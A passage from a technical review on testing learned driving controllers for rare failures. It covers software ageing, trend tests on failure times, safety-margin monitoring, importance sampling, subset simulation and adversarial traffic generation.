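Only the motorway rate rises at every step. The average over the four tasks rises only slightly, from 7.5% in stationary conditions to 8.2% at the highest level. Results also vary widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 4 to 5 percentage points on the motorway, about as large as the whole rise, and over 17 points on the racetrack.

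Some of the numbers may also be wrong. In the merging task, the paper reports collision rates of 0.1231 and 0.1992 and, for the same conditions, minimum distances of 12.31 and 19.92 m. The digits are the same, and so are most of the standard deviations. At the highest level, the collision rate is 0.0254 and the minimum distance is 25.41 m. If the true collision rate there were 0.2541, the merging collision rate would also rise from each level to the next. Individual values in the table therefore deserve little weight.

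Tomashevskiy also tested the same agents with a shield, a program that replaces actions that would bring the vehicle too close to others. The shield reduced the average collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7%. But the shielded rate rose from 0.15% in stationary conditions to 1.0% at the highest level, a much larger relative increase than without the shield. Someone who tested a shielded controller only in stationary conditions could badly underestimate its failure rate in other conditions. Each level was a separate test, so the study does not measure what happens as driving time accumulates.

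### Software that slows down or fails

Programs can also slow down or fail after long operation, which engineers call software ageing. In *Software Aging in a Real-Time Object Detection System on an Edge Server*, Watanabe, Machida and colleagues (2023) say the common causes include accumulated rounding errors and memory leaks, in which a program claims memory and never releases it. They cite the Patriot missile defence system, whose clock was off by about a third of a second after 100 hours without a restart.

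Driving software has memory faults too. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) describes an analysis of 499 bugs in two open-source driving systems, Apollo and Autoware. Memory was one of the 13 root causes listed in that analysis. Memory errors can also occur immediately, so this does not establish how often long operation causes them.

Growing delay is the most direct danger for a controller. In *An Empirical Study on Software Aging of Long-Running Object Detection Algorithms*, Pietrantuono, Cotroneo and colleagues ran 24 combinations of algorithm, software library and image set for at least 12 hours each. They looked for trends using two standard tools, the Mann–Kendall test and Sen's slope. The Mann–Kendall test compares every pair of measurements to check whether later values tend to be lower or higher than earlier ones. Sen's slope is the median of the slopes between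 all pairs and measures how fast the values change.

The number of images processed per second fell in 13 of the 24 runs, rose in seven and had no significant trend in four. The average slowdown was negligible, at 0.015 images per second over 12 hours. Memory was the bigger problem, with losses in the hundreds of megabytes.

Small trends can still matter if they continue. In one run, the software initially processed 2.14 images per second, and Pietrantuono and colleagues calculate that this would fall to 1.03 within about a month. Each image would then take half a second longer, during which a car at 25 m/s travels another 12.5 m. This estimate extends a 12-hour trend sixtyfold, and the researchers expect the software to run out of memory much earlier.

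Watanabe and colleagues ran an object detector continuously for ten days on small, cheap computers. With the largest images, the computers began to rely heavily on swap space, slower storage that stands in for memory, only after about 200 hours. The detector also saved every image by default, which filled the memory card. When the card was full, the detector kept running, but a separate monitoring program stopped because it could no longer write to its log. The monitoring program stopped after an average of 24 hours with the smallest images and 115 hours with the largest. A tester whose logging program stopped like this could mistake missing data for failure-free driving, so the test should include a check that the log is still growing.

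Some memory leaks depend more on elapsed time than on the amount of work. *Characterizing Software Aging in GPU-Based LLM Serving Systems* (2026) tested servers that run language models. In one, memory use grew by 31 KB per hour when the server was fully loaded and by 103 KB per hour when it was nearly idle. If driving software had a leak like this, a simulation running ten times faster than real time would show only a tenth as much memory growth per simulated hour. The tester should therefore also run the complete software at normal speed for as long as it will run between restarts.

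Functional tests do not find faults that appear only in long runs. *Software Aging in LLM-Generated Applications* (2026) reaches this conclusion for programs written by language models, which passed these tests and then degraded as they kept running.

### Isolating the cause

Several things age at once during a long run, so a fall in the safety margin could have any of several causes. The following tests distinguish between them.

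| Test | What the tester changes | What a difference in safety indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh and aged start on the same scenario | everything that has aged | ageing matters in this scenario |
| One component aged at a time | for example, only tyre grip | this component is enough to cause harm |
| Reset during the run | for example, only the integral | the cleared state contributed to the problem |
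| Identical laps early and late | elapsed time | the whole drive has become more or less safe |

In the first test, the tester saves the state of the simulation after, say, five hours. They run 200 short scenarios twice, once with the saved controller memory, software and vehicle condition (the aged version) and once with all three reset (the fresh version), keeping the traffic and starting speeds the same. Scenarios that end the same way in both versions don't show whether ageing affects safety. Suppose only the aged version crashes in 12 scenarios and only the fresh version crashes in 3. If ageing had no effect, each of these 15 crashes would be equally likely to occur in either version, and the chance of 12 or more in the aged version would be 1.8%.

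Ageing one component at a time identifies individual causes but misses crashes that only a combination of aged components would cause. Suppose a scenario leaves 15 m to spare, worn brakes use up 10 m and a slower computer uses up another 10 m. Neither fault causes a crash alone, but together they do. After the single-component tests, the tester should run at least one test with all components aged. If the result is much worse than the single-component tests suggest, testing pairs of aged components can help find the combination responsible.

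In simulation, the tester can compare running with and without a reset from exactly the same state. They copy the simulation at hour five, set the integral to zero in one copy, and let the other continue unchanged. If the margin recovers only in the reset copy, the integral contributed to the problem. A sudden jump in an input can itself cause hard braking or acceleration, so the first minute after the reset needs separate analysis. A real vehicle's run can't be copied, so the tester should choose the reset times at random in advance. Otherwise they may reset the vehicle when it is driving badly and mistake the effect of easier traffic for a benefit of the reset.

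A tester can check whether safety worsens during a continuous drive by repeating identical laps, for example comparing laps 1 to 20 with laps 181 to 200 at the same lead-vehicle speeds. Any difference may combine the effects of ageing with those of changes in weather and light. If a second, fresh vehicle drives the same laps during the later period, both vehicles meet the same weather and light, so a difference between them suggests ageing.

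### Failure rate against elapsed time

The simplest analysis divides the number of failures in each hour of elapsed time by the total driving time in that hour, since runs that end in a collision add no driving time afterwards. If 100 runs start and only 40 are still going in the tenth hour, four collisions in that hour give a rate of 0.1 per hour of driving. Dividing by all 100 runs would wrongly give 0.04.

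Even a correct calculation can hide degradation if the runs differ in difficulty. Suppose half the runs have traffic that causes 0.5 collisions per hour and the other half 0.05, and neither rate changes. The combined rate starts at 0.275 per hour. After five hours most of the difficult runs have ended, and the rate among the remaining runs has fallen to 0.093, although the controller has not improved. Such a fall could hide a real increase in danger, so the tester should calculate the rate separately for easy and difficult traffic.

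To summarise the trend in one number, the tester can fit a Weibull distribution to the time until the first failure in each run. Its failure rate after t hours is

h(t) = (γ/α)(t/α)^(γ−1)

where α sets the time scale and γ is the shape. If γ is 1, the rate is constant. Above 1 it rises and below 1 it falls. With γ = 2, the rate after ten hours is ten times the rate after one. The curve cannot fall and then rise, so it fits poorly if the vehicle is most at risk in the first minute, while it settles behind the lead vehicle, and again after several hours.

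Estimates from a few failures are rough. *Assessing Product Reliability*, part of a handbook from the US standards institute NIST, works through an example in which six of ten units failed. The estimated shape was 1.27, but according to the handbook, such a small sample makes it difficult to choose between a rising and a constant failure rate.

When a run continues after each failure, as it should after a safe-distance violation, the tester needs a different model. In the power-law model, the expected number of failures by time t is (t/a)ᵇ, and b above 1 means that failures are becoming more frequent. Some engineers call this a Weibull process, but NIST advises against the name because people can confuse repeated failures in one system with first failures in many. *Trend testing in reliability engineering* (Bohoris, 1996) warns that the common practice of fitting lifetime distributions to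 maintenance data is sometimes invalid, and describes ways to check for a trend.

NIST recommends plotting the data before any formal test. If the curve of cumulative failures over time bends upwards, or the intervals between failures shrink, the system is probably getting worse.

### The Laplace test and small counts

The Laplace test checks whether failures come late in a run more often than chance would explain. If the failure rate is constant, failures spread evenly over the run, and their average time should be close to the midpoint. For n failures in a run of length T, the statistic is

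U = (average failure time − T/2) / (T/√(12n))

The denominator is how much the average typically varies by chance. Positive values of U suggest degradation, and a value above 1.645 is significant at the one-sided 5% level.

Suppose a controller commits violations at 20, 55, 70, 85 and 95 hours of a 100-hour run. The average is 65 hours, so

U = (65 − 50) / (100/√60) = 15/12.9 ≈ 1.16

The result is not significant, even though four of the five violations came in the second half of the run and the intervals between the last four were shrinking. A constant failure rate would produce a value at least this high about 12% of the time. With five violations, the average violation time would have to exceed 71 hours for the result to be significant. With the same average of 65 hours, it would take 11 violations.

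The power-law model leads to the same conclusion. The estimated b is 1.8, which would mean a steep rise, but its 90% confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 3.3, with values that range from improvement to serious degradation.

Five failures are too few to establish that a controller's failure rate is constant. If the rate doubled steadily over the run, the Laplace test would have only about an 11% chance of detecting the increase from five failures. It would need about 165 failures for an 80% chance, or about 26 if the rate rose tenfold.

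Minitab's *What is a trend test?*, a help page for a statistics program, recommends the simpler constant-rate model if the test finds no trend. This is a poor default for a safety test with few failures, because the trend test then has almost no power to reject a constant rate. Every method that uses a constant rate to choose a test distance would depend on that assumption. The tester can report the range of trends consistent with the data.

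The choice of test can also change the conclusion. NIST gives the failure times of a prototype that engineers repaired and improved during 1,500 hours of testing. Most of its ten failures came early, and all of NIST's trend plots suggest improvement. The Laplace statistic for these data is −1.33, which is not significant. The military handbook test, which puts more weight on very early failures, gives a probability of about 1% that an improvement this strong would appear by chance. Testers should choose one test before seeing the data, because running both and reporting the more convenient result will raise too many false alarms or miss real trends.

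Clustered violations cause a different error. If the margin hovered around zero, each of the five violations could be recorded as a brief series of four. Counting all 20 would double U to 2.32, which looks significant even though the extra counts add no new information. The tester therefore has to apply the rule for merging nearby violations before running the trend test.

Repeated runs make it easier to collect enough failures. Lindqvist (2014), in *TMA4275 Lifetime Analysis*, shows how to combine several systems in one military handbook test, even if they ran for different lengths of time and have different failure rates. His example combines three systems with three, two and one failures, too few to test separately with any confidence, and finds no sign of a trend (p = 0.58). The test checks only whether each system's failure rate stays constant, so a run with difficult traffic does not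 distort the result as long as the difficulty stays the same throughout that run.

### Monitoring the safety margin

The margin is measured at every time step, so it can reveal degradation long before there are enough failures for a statistical test. A standard method is the cumulative sum (CUSUM), which adds up small shortfalls in the margin until their total is too large to attribute to chance.

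For example, the tester divides a run into ten-minute blocks and records the 5th percentile of the margin in each. In early driving this value averages 5 m with a standard deviation of 1 m, and the tester wants to detect a fall of 1 m. After each block with value x, they update the sum

S = max(0, previous S + 4.5 − x)

and raise an alarm when it exceeds 5. Ordinary blocks average above 4.5 m and keep pulling the sum back towards zero. If the average falls to 4 m, the sum grows by about 0.5 per block and triggers an alarm after about ten blocks, or 1.7 hours. With no degradation, a false alarm would occur about once every 156 hours.

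These figures assume that the blocks are independent and roughly normally distributed. In real driving, a traffic jam can lower the margin for an hour, so several low-margin blocks occur in a row and false alarms become more frequent.

*Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg and Mannor, 2020) addresses this problem for fixed, trained agents. Its method records many episodes under normal conditions and measures how much the reward varies at each time step and how rewards at different steps depend on one another. It then averages the rewards, giving less weight to noisy steps. To set the alarm threshold, it repeatedly draws whole episodes from the normal recordings and joins them into artificial test runs. Drawing whole episodes preserves the dependence between neighbouring steps, so the threshold reflects how often real data would cause a false alarm.

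The researchers tested the method on a simulated pendulum, a running robot and a walking humanoid. The false alarm rate stayed close to the intended 5% per 30 to 50 episodes. When they raised the penalty for control actions, their tests detected the change in every run, usually within a few episodes, while a test of the ordinary average and a standard CUSUM often missed it. In the pendulum task, the test of the ordinary average detected nothing even when the penalty tripled. The standard tests sometimes did worse with whole episodes than with the first 100 steps, because the later steps were noisier.

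A weighted test can also miss a decline in performance. When the researchers lengthened the pendulum's pole, some rewards fell but the most heavily weighted ones rose slightly. Running the new and standard tests together solved this problem with little loss of sensitivity.

A tester could apply the same method to a vehicle's safety margins, treating each lap as an episode. The recordings of normal driving should come from the first laps of many separate runs, because one long run may already include ageing. Greenberg and Mannor used 3,000 to 10,000 recorded episodes, but about 300 gave reasonable results for the running robot. None of their tasks involved driving. The changes they introduced were sudden, so the method still needs testing on slow degradation.

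*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) is an older paper that proposed a broader set of reliability measures, covering both ordinary variation and the worst cases. It measured variation by the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, and the worst cases by conditional value at risk, the average of the worst results. With 1,000 test drives and a cut-off of 1%, this is the average of the ten worst.

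They applied these measures over time within a training run, across training runs, and across repeated drives (rollouts) of a finished policy. Only the measures across rollouts describe a frozen controller. The algorithms with the best typical performance were not always the most reliable. The comparison included DDPG, the method behind the cruise-control agent. Later, *Domain-driven Metrics for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applied the measures to epidemic control, and *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) applied them to agents that defend computer networks.

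Drawdown is the fall from the best result so far to the current one, and Chan and colleagues use it to find large losses that build up slowly during training. Suppose the 5th percentile of a frozen controller's margin in six successive hours is 5.0, 5.2, 4.9, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.1 m. The drawdown in the last hour is 1.1 m, which is not good evidence of degradation by itself, because half of all random orders of these values would contain a drawdown that large. It only requires the 5.2 to come before the 4.1. The Mann–Kendall test compares every pair of hours. Here the later value is lower in 13 of the 15 pairs, and only 2.8% of random orders would have at least that many falls. If the hours are independent and the traffic was similar throughout, this result is good evidence of degradation.

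## Finding rare failures with fewer runs

A reliable controller produces few failures for a tester to count or study. In most random runs, the lead vehicle drives steadily and the controller follows it without difficulty. A tester can avoid much of this uneventful driving by choosing dangerous conditions.

Uesato and colleagues separate failure search from risk estimation. Failure search means finding at least one failure, which engineers can then study and repair. Risk estimation means measuring how often failures occur in ordinary conditions. Failure search is easier than risk estimation, but its results are easier to misread.

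### Why a search result gives no failure rate

Suppose a search program adjusts the lead vehicle's braking and makes each of two cruise controllers crash within 20 runs. One controller crashes when the lead vehicle brakes hard at a short gap, which happens once in 10,000 drives. The other crashes only if the lead vehicle brakes, accelerates and brakes again at exact intervals, which happens once in a billion drives. The controllers' failure rates differ by a factor of 100,000, even though the search worked equally well on both.

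A search that finds nothing is just as hard to interpret. The upper bound of 3/M after M clean runs applies only if the tester draws the runs at random from the driving conditions of interest. A search program might run 3,000 variations of one harmless situation.

To get a failure rate from directed runs, the tester has to know how much more often each condition occurred in the test than in ordinary driving.

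### Importance sampling

Let x stand for the conditions of a run, such as the starting gap and how hard the lead vehicle brakes. These conditions occur with probability p(x) in ordinary driving, and the controller then fails with probability f(x). The failure rate per run is

P = Σ p(x) f(x)

The tester draws the conditions from another distribution, q(x), that favours dangerous ones. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

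P = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × f(x)

This is an average over the tester's own runs, in which each failure counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. The ratio is the weight, w(x). After n runs, the estimate is

P̂ = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) cᵢ

where cᵢ is 1 if run i failed and 0 if it did not. The estimate is correct on average as long as q(x) is above zero wherever the controller can fail in ordinary driving.

For example, the lead vehicle brakes hard in 1 of every 1,000 ordinary episodes, and the controller crashes in 10% of those, so the true rate is 1 crash in 10,000 episodes. The tester runs 1,000 episodes and makes the lead vehicle brake hard in half of them, so each crash in a hard-braking episode has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. With 50 crashes, the estimate is 50 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.0001, which matches the true rate. The typical error of such a test is about 14%. Random testing would need about 530,000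 episodes to be as precise.

If the controller also crashes once in every 10,000 episodes without hard braking, for a reason the tester did not foresee, the true crash rate doubles to 2 in 10,000. An episode without hard braking has a weight of 0.999/0.5, or about 2, roughly a thousand times the weight of one with hard braking.

| Result of the 1,000 episodes | Chance | Estimated crashes per 10,000 episodes |
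|---|---|---|
| No crash without hard braking | 95% | 1 |
| One crash without hard braking | 5% | 21 |

The average over many such tests would be right, but a single test typically gives half the true rate and occasionally gives ten times the true rate. The low estimate is more misleading because it comes with 50 equally weighted crashes, which look like solid evidence. For this controller, the directed test is no more precise than 1,000 random episodes.

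The best choice of q depends on where the failures are. Uesato and colleagues prove that the error is smallest when q(x) is proportional to p(x)√f(x). In the example, this means the lead vehicle should brake hard in about 3% of episodes, which would cut the number of episodes needed by only about half compared with random testing. The saving is limited because testing hard braking more often does little to find crashes that happen without it.

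A simple safeguard is to draw a tenth of the runs from ordinary driving. Then q(x) is never less than a tenth of p(x), no weight can exceed 10, and the variance of the estimate is at most about ten times that of random testing. This limits the harm from a bad choice of q, but q must still be chosen well for the estimate to improve on random testing.

Long runs are harder still, because a run's weight is the product of the weights of its intervals. Suppose the tester raises the chance of hard braking from 1% to 10% in every ten-second interval. Each interval without hard braking multiplies the run's weight by 1.1, and each interval with it multiplies the weight by 0.1. An hour with the expected 36 episodes of hard braking has a weight of about 3 × 10⁻²³, while an hour with none has a weight of about 8 × 10¹⁴. The estimate would depend on runs that almost never occur in the test. To avoid this,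 the tester can change the traffic at only a few chosen moments in a long run.

### Learning from weaker versions of the controller

Choosing the best q requires knowing f(x), the chance of failure in each condition, but a reliable controller fails too rarely for a tester to measure f(x) directly. In the founding work on this problem for learned controllers, Uesato and colleagues (2018) estimated f(x) from the controller's training history. Early versions of a controller fail often, and the training program has already recorded their failures.

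The researchers trained a second neural network to predict whether a training episode would end in failure, given its starting conditions, the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the agent's actions. For their racing agents, the starting conditions were twelve numbers describing the shape of the track. The researchers used the last 150,000 training episodes and left out the beginning of training, when the agents failed very often. Training the predictor took about five minutes.

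To search for a failure, the program generates 1,000 random tracks, runs the agent only on the track with the highest predicted chance of a crash, and repeats this until the agent crashes. This took a median of 5 episodes, compared with 1,000 for random testing, and 1.1 minutes of computing time, compared with 2.7 hours. When the time to train the predictor is included, the search was 27 times faster than random testing. For the simulated humanoids, the search took a median of 33 episodes, compared with 110,000 for random testing.

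The researchers also tried replaying the starting conditions of past training failures. This method needs no predictor, and it often beat random testing on the humanoids, but one humanoid had learned to handle every recorded failure and still fell in other conditions. Replay did not help with the racing agents, which had trained on harder tracks than those in the test. Fewer than 20 of the recorded tracks were therefore relevant, and none produced a crash.

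To estimate the failure rate, the program keeps each random track with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted chance of failure, then weights the results to correct for this selection. It needed 750 episodes to get within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% confidence, while random testing needed 11,000. The researchers had measured the true rates with five million random episodes per agent. A factor of three is a wide margin, since with a true rate of one in 1,000, any estimate between one in 3,000 and one in 333 would count as correct.

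Compared with random testing, estimation needed about 15 times fewer episodes and search about 200 times fewer. The reduction was smaller for estimation because an estimate has to include all kinds of crash in the right proportions, while search can succeed by finding the same kind every time. For the humanoids, estimation also took fewer episodes than random testing (15,000 against 510,000).

The researchers used this method to choose among 50 versions of a humanoid controller, most of which random testing could not rank. It picked a version more than three times as reliable as the one random testing picked. Reliability did not rise steadily during training, so the researchers could not assume the last version was the most reliable.

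The method assumes that old and new versions fail in related ways. Uesato and colleagues illustrate this by writing the chance of failure as

f(x, θ) = g(x) h(θ)

where g is the difficulty of the conditions and h is the weakness of version θ. A wrong value of h does no harm, because it scales every prediction equally and leaves the ranking of the tracks unchanged. A wrong g does matter. Suppose early versions crashed in sharp bends, but the final version crashes only in shallow bends after a long straight. If the predictor gives sharp bends a 0.1 chance of failure and shallow ones 0.0001, the test will rarely include shallow bends, and one crash there will count as much as 32 crashes in sharp bends.

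Uesato and colleagues point out that a predictor trained on weaker agents usually overestimates the chance of failure, which makes it less likely to overlook a dangerous condition. They also suggest running random tests alongside the directed ones and using the random result if it includes several failures. This at most doubles the number of runs. Their racing agents drove on empty tracks, so the study doesn't show how well the method would work in traffic.

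The cruise-control agent trains for only 500 episodes, which is far too few to copy this approach directly. A tester could instead save the agent at several stages of training and run each version thousands of times in varied traffic.

### Subset simulation

If the tester can measure how close each run came to failure, they do not need a history of failures. Subset simulation reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. Let m be the smallest safety margin in a run. The chance of a violation is then

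P(m < 0) = P(m < m₁) × P(m < m₂, given m < m₁) × … × P(m < 0, given m < m_k)

The tester starts with 1,000 random episodes and finds the margin that the worst 100 fell below, say 12 m. They then make small random changes to those 100, for example to the starting gap or the lead vehicle's braking, and run the changed versions. A changed episode replaces the old one only if its margin is also below 12 m. A further acceptance rule stops the changes from making rare conditions too common. Once there are 1,000 episodes below 12 m, the tester repeats the process with the worst 100 of these.

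| Smallest margin below | Share of episodes from the previous level |
|---|---|
| 12 m | 10% |
| 6 m | 10% |
| 2 m | 10% |
| 0 m (a violation) | 20% |

Multiplying the shares from the 3,700 runs gives a violation rate of one in 5,000. If the episodes at each level were independent, the error would be about 18%, and random testing would need about 160,000 episodes to match it. In practice the error is larger, because each new episode resembles the one it came from.

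The method works only if runs with smaller margins are closer to the failure. Uesato and colleagues did not use it because their failure signal was binary, with no intermediate values to guide the search. Like extrapolation from near misses, the method also misses sudden failures that follow normal margins.

A cruise controller is better suited to subset simulation. *Self-Improving Safety Performance of Reinforcement Learning Based Driving with Black-Box Verification Algorithms* (Dagdanov, Durmus and Ure, 2022) describes one that was trained by reinforcement learning and tested with several methods, including adaptive multilevel splitting, a close relative of subset simulation. Four numbers defined each scenario: both vehicles' starting speeds, the starting gap and the lead vehicle's target speed. The levels were successively lower values of time to collision, a measure that can miss close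 following when the vehicles' speeds are nearly equal.

They also used the cross-entropy method, which builds a distribution for importance sampling in stages. The program draws random scenarios, shifts the distribution towards the most dangerous ones, and repeats. The ideal distribution would contain only failures, each with a weight equal to the failure rate, but calculating it would require knowing the failure rate. The program therefore looks for the closest match within a simple family of distributions. If that family has a single peak, the program can concentrate on one type of failure and sample another too rarely.

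Dagdanov and colleagues add the dangerous scenarios to a library and continue training the controller on them. They report that several rounds of this significantly reduced collisions. Because retraining changes the controller, it needs new tests on scenarios outside the library.

### Training the traffic to be dangerous

The danger on a busy road depends on more than the starting conditions, because other drivers can brake or cut in at any moment. A simulation that can change every vehicle's behaviour at every step has too many possibilities to search one by one.

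*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) uses reinforcement learning to train the surrounding traffic instead of the vehicle under test. Nearly all the simulated vehicles follow behaviour modelled on recorded traffic. At selected moments, a neural network sets the probability that one particular vehicle makes a dangerous move. Limiting the changes to a few moments keeps the importance-sampling weights from varying too widely.

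Most driving data are useless for this training because no crash is near. The researchers therefore keep only the moments when a crash is possible within a short time, such as the next second. In one demonstration, the network controlled the eight vehicles nearest the tested one and earned 20 points for each crash. The filter removed 80.5% of complete episodes and 99.3% of time steps. The network learned to cause crashes from the remaining data but learned nothing useful when trained without the filter.

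Estimating a crash rate requires traffic that causes crashes without giving any of them an enormous weight. The reward is zero for a run without a crash. For a run with a crash, it is minus the product of two weights, one calculated from the traffic the network is learning to produce and the other from the traffic that generated the training data. Averaged over training, this product equals the expected squared weight of a crash in the final test. This expected value determines how much the estimate varies, so a higher reward means the tester needs fewer runs. The researchers kept the data-generating traffic fixed. When they let it change along with the network, crashes became more frequent but the estimated rate was too low.

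On a simulated two-lane motorway with 400-metre drives, random testing needed 190 million runs to measure the crash rate to within 30%. Testing with the trained traffic needed 91,000, about 2,100 times fewer. At a simulated German roundabout, random testing needed 8.91 million runs and the trained traffic needed 3,760.

In the motorway tests, 0.32% of runs in the trained traffic ended in a crash, compared with 0.000016% in ordinary traffic, so an unweighted estimate would have been about 20,000 times too high. The weighted estimates agreed with the results from ordinary traffic, both for the overall crash rate and for the breakdown by type and severity. Few studies check their estimates against brute-force testing like this. However, the 234 million runs in ordinary traffic included only about 37 crashes, so the benchmark is uncertain by about 30%, and the comparison for any one type of crash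 uses even fewer crashes.

Feng and colleagues then tested a real car, a Lincoln MKZ hybrid, on a 4-kilometre motorway test track and on Mcity, an urban test track in Michigan. The other vehicles existed only in a traffic simulator, which synchronised their positions with the car's, so they could cut in dangerously without risk of damage. Cameras and radar can't detect virtual vehicles, so this arrangement does not test the car's ability to detect traffic.

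According to the paper, the method speeds up testing by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* gives a factor of 1,000 in its headline and a 99.99% cut in test miles in the text, which would be a factor of 10,000. The saving depends on how rare crashes are and how well the trained traffic suits the vehicle, so none of these figures applies to every test.

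The car ran Autoware, an open-source driving system that was not built with reinforcement learning. The track runs are therefore evidence that the method works with a physical car, but not evidence about learned controllers.

Traffic designed to endanger one vehicle may also be a poor test of another. Researchers often develop such traffic with a surrogate, a simplified stand-in for the vehicle under test. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) extends the dense-learning approach to find the critical situations in which the surrogate and the real vehicle differ most in safety. Uesato and colleagues face the same difficulty when they use weaker versions of a controller as stand-ins.

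### Adaptive stress testing and a commercial truck

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way for a system to fail. Engineers first used it on aircraft collision-avoidance systems. A learning program disturbs the simulation at every step, for example by adding errors to sensor readings. It earns a higher score for causing a failure with plausible disturbances.

Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, use the following score:

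- at each step, log p(a), where p(a) is the probability density of the disturbance a;
- at the end of a run with a collision, 0;
- at the end of a run without a collision, −α − c × d_min, where d_min is the smallest distance to another vehicle, and α and c are constants.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the total score favours likely sequences. A crash caused by one braking manoeuvre with a probability of 0.001 contributes −6.9, while a crash that needs five independent sensor errors, each with a probability of 0.01, contributes −23. The distance term guides the program towards a collision before it has found one.

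The likelihood of one sequence is not a failure rate, because the rate depends on all the sequences that lead to failure, and thousands of slightly different ones may cause the same crash.

Warner and colleagues tested a commercial trucking system in a simulated motorway scenario in which a vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck. They added errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. At 50 m, these errors had a standard deviation of 2 m along the road. The truck's planner uses a hierarchy of rules to choose a path and mathematical optimisation to refine it, so it is not a learned controller. In random tests, a simple driver model crashed in 40.1% of runs, while the truck's planner never crashed.

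The researchers compared adaptive stress testing with diffusion-based failure sampling. A diffusion model is a neural network that learns to turn random noise into new examples resembling its training data, which here are sequences of sensor errors. The program runs a batch of sequences, keeps the 30% that bring the truck closest to another vehicle, retrains the model on those and generates a new batch. Like subset simulation, this method approaches failure through successively smaller distances.

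| Method | Training runs | Test runs | Test runs with a collision | Average log-probability of collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | none | 2,000 | 0% | none |
| Adaptive stress testing | 1,000 | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 1,000 | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 |

The 94.6% figure measures how well the program learned to cause collisions. The 2,000 random runs are consistent with any collision rate up to about 0.15%. Warner and colleagues do not weight the collisions to estimate a rate, even though the paper's title includes "importance sampling".

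Diffusion-based sampling found fewer collisions than adaptive stress testing, but those collisions were more varied and needed sensor errors that were more likely to occur. The log-probabilities depend on how long each run lasted before the collision, so the gap between the two methods' values is only a rough guide to how much more likely the errors were. Adaptive stress testing tended to repeat one pattern. When the researchers grouped its sequences by shape and replayed the typical pattern of each group, the truck collided again in every scenario they tried. Engineers can use such patterns to diagnose the fault.

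A sequence's probability depends on the noise model, which treats errors at different time steps as independent. Under this assumption, 50 successive errors in the same direction have a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵, but a badly aligned sensor would produce them routinely. The search could therefore rank a realistic fault as almost impossible. Warner and colleagues chose the model as an upper limit on acceptable sensor error and did not measure real sensor noise. They leave the difference between simulation and real driving for later work.

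### When a directed search does no better than random testing

In 2023, Haq and colleagues reported that a tester trained by reinforcement learning found more failures in a driving system than random testing did. Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) and found that the advantage came from how the software detected collisions.

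The learned tester controlled the car in front, a pedestrian and the weather in CARLA. Its goal was to make the driving system, TransFuser, break six requirements, such as staying in its lane and avoiding collisions. TransFuser is a neural network trained without reinforcement learning. Giamattei and colleagues gave each method four hours per attempt and made 20 attempts on each of three routes.

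The original comparison used the simulator's collision sensor for the learned tester but relied only on calculated distances for random testing. When the sensor detected a collision, the calculated distance was often slightly above zero, so the software did not count the collision. The table gives the average number of violations per attempt.

| Route | Learned tester | Random testing, with collision sensor | Random testing, distances only |
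|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

With the same sensor, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable. The apparent difference between them had come entirely from definitions of a collision that differed by a few centimetres.

Giamattei and colleagues also explain why the learned tester learned so little. It stored its experience in a table with a separate row for every exact combination of 19 measurements, such as positions and speeds. Combinations almost never repeated, so it could rarely reuse what it had learned. It also spent much of its time trying to make the car hit fixed objects. Getting near them earned high rewards, but the car almost never hit one.

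The researchers then built an improved tester designed only to cause collisions with the car in front. It used a neural network, which can apply experience from one situation to similar ones. It found about twice as many collisions as random testing on the straight and right-turn routes, but fewer on the left-turn route. The tester's reward increased as the two cars got closer, and on the left-turn route it learned to keep them close without making them collide.

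The improved tester found more collisions but few new weaknesses. On all three routes, TransFuser crashed when the car in front had stopped partly in its lane, often after hitting a roadside obstacle. Most of the extra collisions were of this kind.

Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, provide more evidence that rewards can be a poor guide. They tested reinforcement-learning agents on four standard tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, driving an underpowered car up a hill and making a humanoid walk. None of these involves driving in traffic, but the agents failed only 56 to 226 times in 100,000 random tests, which is rare enough to make the problem realistic.

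The method doesn't use the reward. An engineer first identifies the hardest starting conditions from the task itself, such as a pole that is already tilted and moving. The program tries these early and places each new test far from the previous ones. For example, if one condition ranges from 0 to 1 and the program has already tested 0.3 and 0.8, it tries 0 next, because 0 is 0.3 from the nearest test and the midpoint between the two tests is only 0.25 away.

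The table gives the average number of tests before the first failure. MDPFuzz and QD are existing methods that use low rewards to guide the search.

| Task | Lin and colleagues | Random testing | MDPFuzz | QD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 63 | 492 | 2,341 | 1,617 |
| Spacecraft landing | 70 | 533 | 616 | 567 |
| Car on a hill | 444 | 2,177 | 96 | 656 |
| Walking humanoid | 525 | 1,261 | 1,268 | 1,789 |

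In the pole task, every successful run earns the same reward, so the reward did not help predict failure, and the methods that relied on it did much worse than random testing. In the hill task, low rewards surrounded the failures, and MDPFuzz did best. Its run count apparently leaves out the 2,000 successful runs that the researchers gave it to start from, about as many as random testing needed to find a failure. Lin and colleagues' method was slower there because the failures were not quite where the researchers expected.

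For the humanoid, the method's advantage over some of the other directed methods was not statistically significant in 20 repetitions. Like any search, the method also does not estimate the failure rate.

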